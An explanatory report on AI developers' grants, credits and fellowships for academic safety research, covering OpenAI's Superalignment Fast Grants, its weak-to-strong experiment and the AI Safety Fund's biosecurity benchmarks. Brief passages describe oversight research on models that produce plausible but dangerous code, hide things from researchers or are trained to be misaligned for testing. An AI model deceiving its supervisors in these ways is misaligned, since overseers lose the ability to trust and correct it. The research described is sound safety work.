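# Grants and model access from AI developers for academic safety researchers

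## What developers offer academic safety researchers

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are known as frontier developers. They run their own safety research, which asks whether models do what people intend and how they might cause harm, and they also support some of this research at universities with money, free use of their models, or both. This support dates back to at least 2022. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has given selected safety researchers access to its model Claude since that year, before Claude was on sale. Larger programs followed from 2023, but it is unclear whether their money and access drew academics towards the developers' priorities or mostly supported work that academics would have done anyway.

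### Why university groups depend on the companies

A trained model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, record its internal activations (the intermediate values it computes), retrain it, or disable parts of it to see what changes. Frontier developers mostly keep the weights of their leading models private. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic say this helps prevent misuse. Researchers have argued that limited access hampers independent evaluation and makes results harder to reproduce.

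Outside researchers get access through an API, which lets their programs send inputs to the company's model and receive its outputs. This is black-box access, meaning that researchers can see the inputs and outputs but not the weights, activations or training data. A good deal of safety research is possible with this access. For example, a group can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests or whether a few typing errors change its answers. But it can rarely establish whether the test questions were in the model's training data, and it cannot trace a false answer to a mechanism inside the model. The company can also withdraw the model, after which nobody outside can rerun the experiment. However, Anthropic accepts requests for access to certain retired models at the standard price, according to its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026).

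Companies also generally charge for API use by the amount of text processed, so large experiments can be expensive. Putting 1,000 questions, each in 20 wordings, to five models takes 100,000 calls, which would cost $1,000 at one cent a call. Research on AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own, can cost far more. The trade magazine R&D World described a July 2026 preprint in which researchers gave agents six days and thousands of dollars in API and computing resources to pursue questions from two unpublished papers. Open-weight models, which anyone may download, avoid the API fee but still need hardware. Microsoft's *AI for all* notes that academics often wait for shared machines that lack the power to run large models. Results from an open model also may not hold for the closed one that most people use.

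Users who pay full price must still follow the usage policy, the developer's rules on what they may do with a model. This is a problem especially for safety research, because a researcher who asks for dangerous instructions to test a model looks, in the logs, much like someone who wants them. Anthropic takes action against any organization whose prompts break the rules too often, whether or not it holds free credits. OpenAI also holds researchers to its policies, and invites those who think it suspended them by mistake to appeal.

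### Forms of support and their terms

An unrestricted gift comes with the fewest obligations for a university. The University of Oregon's *Treatment of Gifts and Sponsored Projects at UO* treats a gift as a one-way transfer. The university owns any intellectual property, publishes as it sees fit, keeps unspent money and charges no overhead (the percentage that universities add to research budgets for buildings and administration). Under its *Guidelines for Gifts, Grants, and Contracts From Industry (The Funding Matrix)*, Louisiana State University refuses any gift that limits a researcher's work beyond a general subject area.

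Google gives much of its academic funding as gifts. It asks applicants how they intend to share their data and code, but for gifts it treats the answer as a non-binding statement of intent. Google therefore has little control over a gift once it has paid. It influences the research earlier, by choosing the topics and the winners, and it scores proposals partly on how well they fit its own research interests. Awards that require a particular Google product are different, because recipients must normally open-source what they build.

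A grant usually comes with an agreement that both sides sign. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of AI research, makes gifts by simple letter, but its grant agreements contain the usual clauses on governing law, intellectual property and indemnification (who bears the cost if someone sues), according to its *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026). At Oregon, the researcher still defines the work under a grant, and the university owns the results and decides what to publish. The sponsor gains an option to license the intellectual property, may ask for advance copies of papers, and receives technical and financial reports. Unspent money goes back to the sponsor unless it approves another use.

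The distinction between a gift and a sponsored grant is not always clear in practice. OpenAI published a template grant agreement for its Superalignment Fast Grants, a 2023 program on controlling AI systems more capable than people, but its *Indirect costs / overhead policy* said that its money for universities would generally be what universities call a gift. OpenAI still asked grantees for a brief email every quarter and expected them to make their results public. Oregon's administrators treat private money as a sponsored project, whatever it is called, if it comes with audit rights, preferential sharing of results or a penalty for non-performance.

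Boston University's *What's the Difference Between a Corporate Gift and Corporate Sponsored Research?* calls sponsored research a quid pro quo in which the company pays for specified work, usually with deliverables on a fixed timetable, and may acquire rights to use the results. LSU's standard contract keeps the university's right to publish but lets the sponsor review papers. When LSU researchers test a sponsor's proprietary materials, the sponsor owns the intellectual property that arises directly from the tests. Evaluating a company's unreleased model looks closer to this kind of testing than to a gift.

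Overhead can greatly change the size of a grant. On a project with $100,000 of direct costs, Google's research awards add nothing for overhead, while OpenAI's Superalignment grants, which capped it at 10 percent, would have added up to $10,000. Jeff Warner, who directs sponsored projects at the University of California, Irvine, told colleagues in 2026 that applications to a separate Google competition, on AI for science, must include the university's full rate of 57 percent, or up to $57,000 on the same project. He explained that Google, a for-profit company, would issue the awards directly. Irvine let its researchers apply only after Google had revised terms that worried the university, which suggests that universities have some bargaining power. When overhead is low, more of the grant goes to the research itself, but the university has to cover building costs from other funds.

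API credits are prepaid use of a model, given in place of cash. Universities cannot deduct overhead from them, and researchers cannot use them to pay a doctoral student. They work only on the models the provider chooses to cover, and their conditions come mostly from the company's ordinary user policies. They can also expire, as OpenAI's do after a year. Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* describes the Gemini Academic Program, under which the company may grant or remove credits at its discretion. Credits probably cost the developer less than their face value, since it forgoes a sale and pays only to run its own servers. Some awards combine credits with cash. Microsoft's *Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2023) offered up to $20,000 in credits on Azure, the company's cloud service. UIDP's *Microsoft Accelerate Foundation Models Research* (2024) describes a later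 round for US minority-serving institutions that paired that sum with $50,000 in unrestricted funding.

Fellowships fund individual researchers. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* included a one-year, $150,000 award for graduate students, split equally between a stipend and computing and research costs. OpenAI's *Do you have any advice for my grant application?* said the company generally hoped to pay the computing money directly to the student, so that the student and not the university would control it. In newer fellowships, researchers work more closely with the company. Anthropic planned its first round for 10 to 15 fellows, who would work full-time for six months on safety questions with mentors from its staff. Who owns the work then depends on what the fellow signs and on any post the fellow keeps at a university.

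Early access lets researchers use a model before release, and deeper access gives them more than ordinary API customers get, such as an exemption from the usage policy. Anthropic reserves nonpublic models for a very small number of pre-deployment testing partners. A researcher who needs an exemption must already be collaborating closely with an Anthropic employee, who can start an internal approval process. Researchers can't apply for either through an open competition. Companies usually want to keep unreleased products confidential, so a university may have to give up some control over when it publishes and how much detail it includes.

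### The programs in October 2026

Most calls for cash grants have closed. Google no longer accepts applications for the award described in its *AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security*, and its 2026 call, covered in its *Application Companion*, concerns quantum computing. Microsoft has also ended its program in favour of an initiative on AI agents, according to its *Accelerating Foundation Models Research*. Developers and philanthropists jointly finance the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, describes the fund's sponsors and plans in *AI Safety Fund* and its latest awards in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* gives the dates of OpenAI's newest scheme. Google still listed its credits in June, according to Tech Dev Notes (2026), a site that mirrors developer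 documentation.

| Program | Sponsor | Form | Size | Status by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment Fast Grants (2023) | OpenAI, with Eric Schmidt | Cash grants and student fellowships | $10 million in all; grants of $100,000 to $2 million | Closed |
| AI Safety Fund (October 2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropic donors | Cash grants | Over $10 million in all; over $5 million to 11 grantees in December 2025 | Frontier Model Forum plans to spend the rest on narrowly scoped projects |
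| Researcher Access Program (reopened February 2025) | OpenAI | API credits | Up to $1,000, valid for 12 months | Open in August 2026 |
| External Researcher Access Program (revised July 2024) | Anthropic | API credits | $1,000, more in rare cases | Open in March 2026 |
| Gemini Academic Program | Google | API credits and higher rate limits | At Google's discretion | Listed in June 2026 |
| AI for Privacy, Safety, and Security (2025 round) | Google | Unrestricted gifts | Up to $100,000 each | Closed |
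| Accelerate Foundation Models Research (2023) | Microsoft | Azure credits, including use of OpenAI models | Up to $20,000 each | Ended |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship (2026) | OpenAI | Stipend, computing, API credits and mentoring | One pilot cohort | Scheduled for September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027, per The Next Web |

All the standing offers in the table are API credits, and when a company states an amount, it is about $1,000. That would cover the hypothetical 100,000-call experiment above, but not the salary of whoever runs it.

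Developers also pay into the Alignment Project, a grant fund of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Grantees are subject to AISI's own rules on direct costs and overhead, which are set out in *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance*.

Developers make much larger offers to academics in general than to safety researchers. In July 2026 OpenAI announced free access to its advanced models for 100,000 researchers through 2027. Each researcher may invite four collaborators and gets a year of service that, according to Axios, is roughly equivalent to a $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro account. At list price that is $2,400 a person, more than double the credits that a safety researcher can normally get. But the offer is for mathematicians, biologists, physicists and others who want to use a model as a research tool. Safety researchers study the model itself and need controlled, repeatable conditions,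 for which a chat subscription is poorly suited. Anthropic also treats scientific projects separately, with their own credits, chiefly for biology. Google's Gemini program combines the two, since it welcomes every discipline and lists safety evaluation among its interests.

OpenAI says of the general offer, "Our strategy is not to decide which scientific problems deserve attention." For its safety programs, however, the company publishes lists of problems that interest it, even where it welcomes work on other topics.

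### Six questions about any program

Programs that look alike can differ greatly in how much influence they give a developer, and six questions can be used to identify these differences.

1. Who pays? Philanthropists put money into both the Superalignment grants and the AI Safety Fund, so neither reflects a developer's wishes alone.
2. Who names the topics? Funders usually do this in a call for proposals, the document that sets out topics, budgets, eligibility and criteria. A call can affect even those who lose, if they reshape their plans in order to apply.
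3. Who selects the winners? Google keeps the choice of recipients and amounts at its sole discretion. A joint fund or a public body may put some distance between the company and the decision.
4. Which models can the researchers study? Credits normally buy access to deployed models, those already released to customers. Problems that a company could still fix before release are then out of reach.
5. What conditions apply? These include reporting and publication duties as well as the usage policy, which can stop a project that no contract forbids.
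6. What did the research produce? An acknowledgement in a paper shows who paid for it, and leaves open whether the paper would have existed without the money.

### Selection and steering

Answering the last of those questions requires distinguishing selection effects from steering effects. A selection effect occurs when a funder picks researchers who already work on its preferred topics, while a steering effect occurs when researchers switch topics to get money or access from a funder.

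A university group might study robustness, meaning whether a model still answers correctly when users misspell words or rephrase a question. The group already has a two-year plan for robustness experiments and some departmental money to start them. A developer then calls for proposals on robustness and the oversight of AI agents, with grants of $200,000. If the group submits its existing plan and wins, the developer has selected research the group already intended to do, though the grant may make the experiments bigger or let them finish sooner.

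Now suppose the group's leader expects the robustness category to be crowded. She shelves the plan and proposes work on overseeing agents, which nobody in the group has studied, because she thinks her odds are better. If the group wins and does that work, the developer has steered its research. The same is true if the group loses but studies agents anyway, because the call for proposals still changed its topic.

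Developer credits can also have a milder influence, changing which models a group studies but not its research topic. A group that planned to test the robustness of open-weight models might switch to the developer's models because the credits are free. Its papers would still be about robustness, but they would describe one company's product, and open-weight models would get less attention.

An outsider could not tell from the developer's list of funded papers which of these things had happened. They would need to know what the group was planning before the call for proposals appeared, or to compare it with similar groups that applied and narrowly missed out on funding.

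## OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to study how to get AI systems far more capable than people to do what people intend. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI said it would devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. That December it launched the $10 million Superalignment Fast Grants for outside researchers.

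### The call for proposals

OpenAI offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and $150,000 fellowships to graduate students. The fellowship included $75,000 for computing and research, and students who needed more could apply for an ordinary grant. One person could join several applications.

Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field." It was openly trying to steer researchers into alignment, not only to fund existing work. These statements do not show how many newcomers won grants.

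The program was fast by academic standards. OpenAI published the call on December 14, 2023, closed applications on February 18, 2024, and promised answers within four weeks. The US National Science Foundation generally aims to answer within six months. The short deadline probably helped groups that already had a suitable plan, because a newcomer had only nine weeks to learn the field and design a project. But OpenAI kept the application simple. It advised applicants to describe their background, their concrete plans and why the work mattered for aligning AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people). That last request gave researchers a reason to describe existing projects in OpenAI's terms, even if they didn't change the work itself.

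### How much came from Eric Schmidt

OpenAI launched the program in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, but its announcement did not give each side's share of the funding. According to Best of AI's *OpenAI thinks superhuman AI is coming and wants to build tools*, a summary of a TechCrunch article, Schmidt was to provide "a portion" of the money. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who then worked at OpenAI and helped create the program, thanked Schmidt publicly without mentioning a sum. A commenter on a post by Yadav on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, one of Schmidt's philanthropic organizations, but cited no evidence.

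Tax records are consistent with this claim but do not confirm it. The nonprofit that controls OpenAI reported $7,610,333 in grants in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024. Kindora, a site that matches charities with funders, reproduces the list of recipients on its page *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*. Fourteen of the payments are labeled "Superalignment Research Grant" and total $4,927,000, just under half of the advertised $10 million. Kindora dates them to 2025, but this seems to be a mistake, because the 22 payments it lists for that year add up exactly to the nonprofit's total for 2024, and Grantable's *OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc* also counts 22 grants in 2024.

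The other half could be Schmidt's contribution, if he paid recipients directly. It could also be fellowships paid to students or awards to universities abroad, which would not appear in the nonprofit's return because it reported no grants above $5,000 to individuals or foreign organizations in 2024. The return would also leave out payments made in other years or by OpenAI's for-profit company.

The $4.9 million could also include some of Schmidt's money. The nonprofit received about $5.02 million in contributions in 2023 and only $4,433 in 2024, and the return does not name the donors. A $5 million gift from Schmidt just before the awards would fit those figures. However, the nonprofit began 2024 with $22.7 million in assets, so it could have paid for the grants without such a gift. Half is therefore a plausible but unconfirmed estimate of Schmidt's share.

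OpenAI said it would review the applications, select prospective winners, carry out due diligence and give final approval. Schmidt had no stated role in choosing the winners.

### The named topics

OpenAI put three research directions at the top of its list.

- **Weak-to-strong generalization** is how a capable model behaves when someone trains it on labels from a less capable supervisor. OpenAI expected people to be the less capable supervisors of future AI systems.
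- **Interpretability** is the study of what happens inside a model. OpenAI suggested using it to build an AI lie detector, which might, for instance, look for differences in a model's internal activations between true and false answers.
- **Scalable oversight** means using AI to help people judge the work of other AI systems. If a model wrote a million lines of code, a second model could flag the suspicious parts for a human reviewer.

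OpenAI then named several other topics more briefly, including honesty and adversarial robustness, which is how well a model holds up when someone tries to make it fail. It also listed chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is whether the reasoning a model writes out reflects how it actually reached its answer. It wanted evaluations and testbeds too, the controlled settings in which researchers can try out safety methods. OpenAI said the list was incomplete, so applicants could propose something else. It did not mention bias or privacy, which many academics would also count as AI safety problems.

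Academics had studied interpretability and adversarial robustness for years before the call. Weak-to-strong generalization was newer, at least under that name, because OpenAI published its first paper on the subject when it announced the grants. Steering should therefore be easiest to see on this topic. But machine learning researchers had long studied how models learn from labels that contain errors, and one of them could have applied with much the same experiments and a new introduction.

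### OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiment

Developers normally rely on people to supervise models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way to train a chatbot, people compare the model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more answers like the ones people prefer. This works only if people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes code that no human expert can follow, its supervisors may reward code that looks right but is dangerous to run.

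In 2023 there were no models on which to test this directly, so OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) proposed a testable analogy, in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large model for the superhuman system. The basic experiment had three steps.

1. The researchers took a model at about the level of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the correct answers to a language task. This was the weak supervisor.
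2. They fine-tuned GPT-4, then the company's best model, on the same kind of correct answers. The result was the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well GPT-4 could do the task with perfect supervision.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4 again, starting from the original model, on the weak supervisor's answers, mistakes included.

In the third step, GPT-4 did better than the model that had supervised it but worse than it would have done with correct answers. This result fell between two plausible outcomes. GPT-4 might have learned to copy its supervisor, including its errors. Or the labels might only have needed to show it which task to do, because it already had most of the relevant ability from its original training.

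The paper measures this with the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong accuracy} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor's accuracy}}$$

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions. The weak supervisor answers 600 correctly, and GPT-4 answers 900 correctly after training on the right answers, so the gap is 300 questions. If GPT-4 answers 750 correctly after training on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered 150 of the 300, for a PGR of 50 percent. A PGR of zero would mean that GPT-4 did no better than its supervisor, and 100 percent would mean that it did as well as when trained on the right answers.

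The team then tried to raise the share by adding a term to the training objective that rewarded GPT-4 for making confident predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. Burns (2023) told researchers in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a talk given five days before the announcement, that this helped on about three quarters of the language tasks. The gains were largest when the supervisor was much weaker than the model it trained. In one comparison, a supervisor with about 60 percent accuracy produced a strong model with over 80 percent. That would be a PGR of at least two thirds with the hypothetical 90 percent ceiling from the example above, but at least four fifths with a ceiling of 85 percent.

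The basic effect was also fairly consistent. Burns reported median accuracy across 22 language classification tasks, using weak and strong models of many sizes, and the stronger models regularly outperformed their supervisors. According to OpenAI, GPT-4 with the confidence method and a GPT-2-level supervisor typically performed between the earlier models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

These results may not apply to superhuman AI. The confidence method did not work on ChatGPT preference data, the records of which answers people prefer. This is a serious limitation because RLHF uses this kind of data. OpenAI also pointed out that future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's errors. Future models will have learned from a great deal of human writing, including its mistakes, while GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting what a weaker model would say.

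Someone in Burns's audience asked whether the researchers could get better results by ignoring the weak labels and just asking the strong model to do the task. Burns replied that this was competitive for the largest models, such as GPT-4, but clearly worse for smaller ones, and that he expected it to stop working in future. The result for the largest models somewhat weakens the practical case for training on weak labels, since those models matter most here.

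The other objection was that the researchers could calculate a PGR only because they knew the correct answers to their tests, which someone supervising a superhuman model would not. Burns agreed that this was an important problem. He suggested that researchers might check whether the supervisor's labels fit several ways of doing the task that lead to different predictions, and not trust the model if they do. But he left most of this to future work.

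The design nonetheless suited universities. Burns told his audience that it needed little computing power and set-up, resembled ordinary machine learning research, and did not require a background in alignment. OpenAI released its code, and a university group could run the same design on two open-weight models of different sizes without access to GPT-4. Interpretability research was harder on OpenAI's own products. The company offered grantees money but did not mention access to its models' internal activations, so anyone studying a model's internals would presumably have used an open-weight one.

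### How closely the call followed the team's own plans

OpenAI mostly wanted academics to study topics its own team was working on. Someone writing on the team's behalf described its main research directions in a comment on *Introducing Superalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the team's launch. They expected scalable oversight to be a large part of aligning models at roughly human level, and named generalization, interpretability, and adversarial training and testing as other core parts of the team's approach.

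| Topic in the grant call | Counterpart in the team's 2023 plans |
|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong generalization | "Easy-to-hard generalization" as a core piece, and the subject of the team's first paper |
| Interpretability | Interpretability, partly automated |
| Scalable oversight | Expected to do much of the work for roughly human-level models |
| Adversarial robustness | Adversarial training |
| Evaluations and testbeds | Training misaligned models on purpose, to check that the team's methods detect them |
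| Honesty, chain-of-thought faithfulness | No separate entry among the core pieces |

Burns, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov co-wrote OpenAI's announcement of the experiment with four others, and also contributed to the grant call. Sutskever contributed to both as well.

This overlap could mean that OpenAI wanted outsiders to do its research for it, or that the team chose the problems it thought most important and recommended them to everyone else. The list would look nearly the same in both cases. Either way, researchers who wanted a grant had good reason to work on something the company was already interested in.

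OpenAI at first planned to reserve more than a fifth of the budget for one topic. In his talk, Burns announced $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work following up the weak-to-strong paper over the next year. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved their money into Fast Grants, so weak-to-strong projects had to compete for it with projects on interpretability, oversight and other topics. OpenAI said that it was still especially keen to support weak-to-strong work.

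Prizes might also have influenced more researchers than grants did. Because a prize rewards finished work, many groups may change their plans in the hope of winning, though only a few are paid. Grant applicants can usually wait for a decision before starting the work, and those who are rejected lose only the time they spent on the proposal. Dropping the prizes therefore probably reduced OpenAI's influence over researchers it never funded.

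### The awards

OpenAI funded 50 of about 2,700 applications, or under 2 percent. If it spent the whole $10 million, the average award was $200,000. It does not appear to have published a full list of winners. The nearest thing is the tax record, which covers these 14 payments:

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| University of California, Berkeley | $950,000 |
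| Stanford University | $524,000 |
| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago (TTIC) | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| University of Michigan | $170,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
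| University of Michigan (second payment) | $102,000 |

All the recipients are academic institutions except EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that builds and studies open models. The five best-funded universities received 68 percent of the money in the table, and no payment was close to the $2 million maximum.

The average payment here is about $352,000, well above $200,000. If each payment is one award and OpenAI spent the full $10 million, the other 36 awards totaled about $5.1 million, or roughly $141,000 each. That is close to the $150,000 student fellowship, so many of the missing awards may have gone to graduate students. This is only a guess, because a university's payment may combine several awards and OpenAI may have spent less than it advertised.

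Some of the money can be matched to particular researchers. Yu Meng at Virginia received $200,000 and Chien-Ju Ho at Washington University received $133,000, the same amounts listed for their universities in the tax record. Zhiyuan Li at TTIC and Sanjeev Arora at Princeton also won support. Princeton's $420,000 might cover more than Arora's work, since researchers are not named in the record. Philip Torr and Constantin Venhoff at Oxford also received an award, probably by another route or in another year, since OpenAI's nonprofit reported no grants above $5,000 to foreign recipients in 2024.

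OpenAI could turn down 98 percent of applicants and still fill the program with people whose interests matched its own. But the roughly 2,650 unsuccessful applications may have influenced the direction of research more than the grants did. If even a tenth of those applicants had developed a new project for the call and then pursued it with other money, OpenAI would have influenced about five times as many projects as it funded. It is hard to know whether this happened, because unsuccessful applicants rarely say publicly that they applied.

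### What grantees had to do

The grants came with few conditions. Besides sending the quarterly email and being expected to publish, grantees had to send OpenAI a write-up at the end, though their papers would usually suffice. Applicants for multi-year funding had to submit a budget for each year and a timeline of milestones. In some cases OpenAI planned to pay these grantees annually, after a brief progress review, which would have given it a chance to object if a project changed direction.

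The 10 percent cap on overhead limited the University of Virginia to about $18,000 of its $200,000 grant, if the grant was meant to cover overhead too.

OpenAI's policy and its answers to applicants don't mention intellectual property. Any terms covering it would have been in the individual agreements, which the company was willing to negotiate, especially with universities. Since OpenAI expected to treat university awards as gifts, the universities probably kept the rights to whatever their researchers produced. Schmidt Sciences, which Schmidt co-founded, also prefers gifts for its AI research awards. It finds that they usually involve less administration than grants and are easier to adapt when circumstances change.

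OpenAI also planned to invite grantees to a Slack workspace with its own researchers, other grantees and other people in the field, and to hold office hours. This informal contact might have been nearly as useful to a newcomer as the money. It also gave OpenAI's researchers a way to influence projects without contractual terms, since a student who hears every week what interests the company's staff may well adjust the next experiment accordingly.

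### After the Superalignment team

In May 2024, weeks after the awards, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Sutskever and Leike had both just resigned. Leike said publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put new products ahead of safety.

The funding did not end with the team. The nonprofit made all $4.9 million of its payments in 2024, though its annual return does not show how much it paid before May. Universities that had received gifts could continue their projects regardless of what happened inside OpenAI. Grantees' contact with staff was more vulnerable, because several of the people who had designed the program had left. Multi-year grantees also needed someone at the company to review their progress. It is unclear who did this, or how long the Slack workspace and office hours continued.

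OpenAI had hoped to renew the student fellowship if the first year went well, but it does not seem to have run a second round. In a 2025 survey of the field, Arb Research found no named successor to the Superalignment team and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. The company still had groups working on interpretability, oversight and robustness, but outside researchers no longer had a single team with a published plan and a budget for people who wanted to help with it. OpenAI's next large cash contribution to outside alignment research was $7.5 million for the UK government's Alignment Project, announced in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

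### The 2026 safety fellowship

OpenAI returned to funding individuals directly with its 2026 Safety Fellowship, which provides a stipend and computing support, plus API credits and a mentor from its staff. Fellows do not get access to the company's internal systems.

The new fellowship lasts less than five months, while the Superalignment fellowship lasted a year. In a year, a doctoral student could pursue most of a thesis chapter, including a few failed experiments. Five months suits a smaller project with a clear plan from the start. The earlier fellows could also spend their $75,000 research budget on any model or hardware, whereas the new fellows' API credits encourage them to study OpenAI's own models.

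Mentoring probably gives OpenAI more influence over the research than the old program did. A Superalignment fellow could send four short emails a year and ignore the office hours, but a fellow with an assigned mentor will regularly discuss the project with someone who knows the company's priorities and may later be asked for a job reference. Good mentors can also save newcomers months of work on problems that others have already solved. But they can't give fellows access to the models' internals, so a fellow who suspects that a model is hiding something will have to test this using only the model's inputs and outputs, or study an open-weight model.

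## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

Four competitors, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the AI Safety Fund on October 25, 2023, with more than $10 million for outside safety research. OpenAI opened its own Fast Grants seven weeks later. No single donor controls a pooled fund, but its independence also depends on who writes its rules and chooses its grantees. The AI Safety Fund changed managers before the results of its second round were announced.

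### Donors and first manager

The four companies shared the cost with four philanthropic donors. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* lists these as Eric Schmidt, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The Forum did not say how much each donor gave, so it is unclear whether the developers paid for more than half of the fund.

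In July 2023 the companies had also signed voluntary commitments at the White House, including one to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. The Forum called the fund an important part of fulfilling that commitment. The fund would focus mainly on new model evaluations, which test what a model can do, and on techniques for red teaming, a structured search for harmful capabilities and outputs. The donors therefore chose the broad subject before any researcher applied. That subject was narrower than OpenAI's list of topics for the Fast Grants, which also covered training methods and interpretability.

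The Forum initially had the Meridian Institute, a US nonprofit, manage the fund through an entity named Meridian Prime. The companies still had a role, as the Forum planned an advisory committee that would include experts from AI companies alongside independent experts and people with experience in grantmaking. Meridian said in *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) that it would draw on the member companies' technical and operational expertise. Neither organization explained whether the company experts would see individual applications or only advise on the research agenda.

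### The invited first round

The fund chose its first grantees by invitation. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, from April 2024, describes "solicited grantees" who would work on new ways to evaluate the capabilities and risks of frontier models. Others could use a form to register interest or comment on the fund's plans.

Inviting grantees is quick, and it makes some sense when few teams can write a good test of dangerous biological knowledge. But a fund that does this mostly reaches people it already knows, who are likely to be working on its topics already. The first round therefore probably did more to support existing lines of research than to change what researchers worked on, although an invited team could still have designed a new project for the money.

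Meridian promised to publish the grantees' names in July 2024. Only two first-round projects can be identified from the Forum's later announcements, and neither belonged to a university. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote a test of virology knowledge, and Nemesys Insights, a private company that studies security threats, wrote one on bacterial weapons. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reported in June 2025 that both teams had finished earlier that year. Both projects presumably date from the first round, since the Forum did not announce any second-round grants until December. This partial evidence suggests that the fund first supported work on biological weapons by specialist organizations outside academia.

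### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how much practical help a model can give someone whose experiment keeps failing, since a model may know a great deal of textbook virology and still be little help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory methods that have both medical and harmful uses, and includes original micrographs and photographs. Experts validated the questions. A question might show a culture that has not grown as expected and ask which of several explanations fit.

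A model gets a point only if it picks every correct statement from a list and rejects every incorrect one. Random guessing would get a five-statement question right about 3 percent of the time, so a score of 20 percent would still reflect considerable knowledge.

SecureBio and its collaborators published scores in April 2025. Expert virologists averaged about 22 percent on questions in their own specialties, even though they could search the internet. OpenAI's o3, one of the strongest models then available, scored about 44 percent and beat 94 percent of the experts.

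Judging by these scores, a novice with a good model had access to better troubleshooting advice than most individual virologists could give, but may not have been able to use it. The test supplies a list of possible answers, while someone at a laboratory bench has to notice that something is wrong, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and carry it out by hand.

The Forum is paying for a separate experiment on this question with Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics. In this uplift study, novices attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, some with a leading AI model and others with only the internet, to measure how much AI help improves their performance. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results to determine whether and when the Forum releases them.

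Developers have used SecureBio's test in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's for Claude 4, both from 2025, include results on its virology questions. Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models that is not one of the fund's donors, gives VCT results for its own model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection counts 279 questions in the full test, not 322, so scores from different companies may not cover the same questions. It reports that the experts averaged 21.1 percent on the text-only questions, close to their overall score, which suggests that the photographs were not the main reason they found the test hard.

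The grant therefore produced a test that the developers needed for their own releases. This is a reasonable use of a pooled fund, because each company would otherwise have had to write or buy a similar test, and a shared one costs less and makes their models easier to compare. Regulators and academic researchers can also get the questions. But when a company runs the test on its own unreleased model, everyone else still depends on that company to run it properly and report the result.

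### The bacterial benchmark

Nemesys Insights started from a criticism of existing biosecurity tests, many of which are long lists of unrelated questions. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2025) points out that the overall score on such a test can be misleading. If a model fails 75 percent of the questions, but its correct answers to the other 25 percent together amount to fairly complete instructions for one dangerous task, the low score understates the risk.

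Their framework instead breaks an attack down into broad categories of activity, then into smaller elements and specific tasks. For each task, the team wrote the questions an attacker might ask, and then the exact prompts an evaluator would give a model. Users of the benchmark can see which steps of an attack a model helps with most and direct safeguards there. The team also included non-biological steps, such as avoiding detection, and questions an unskilled attacker would ask. It wanted prompts that ordinary search tools could not answer, since a model that only repeats what is easy to find adds little danger.

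The finished set contains about 1,000 prompts. In June 2025 the Forum was withholding the data and related papers until a review determined whether publishing them would be dangerous. Ackerman and colleagues wrote that they wanted the framework to help model developers reduce these risks, so the company's aims were close to those of the fund's donors.

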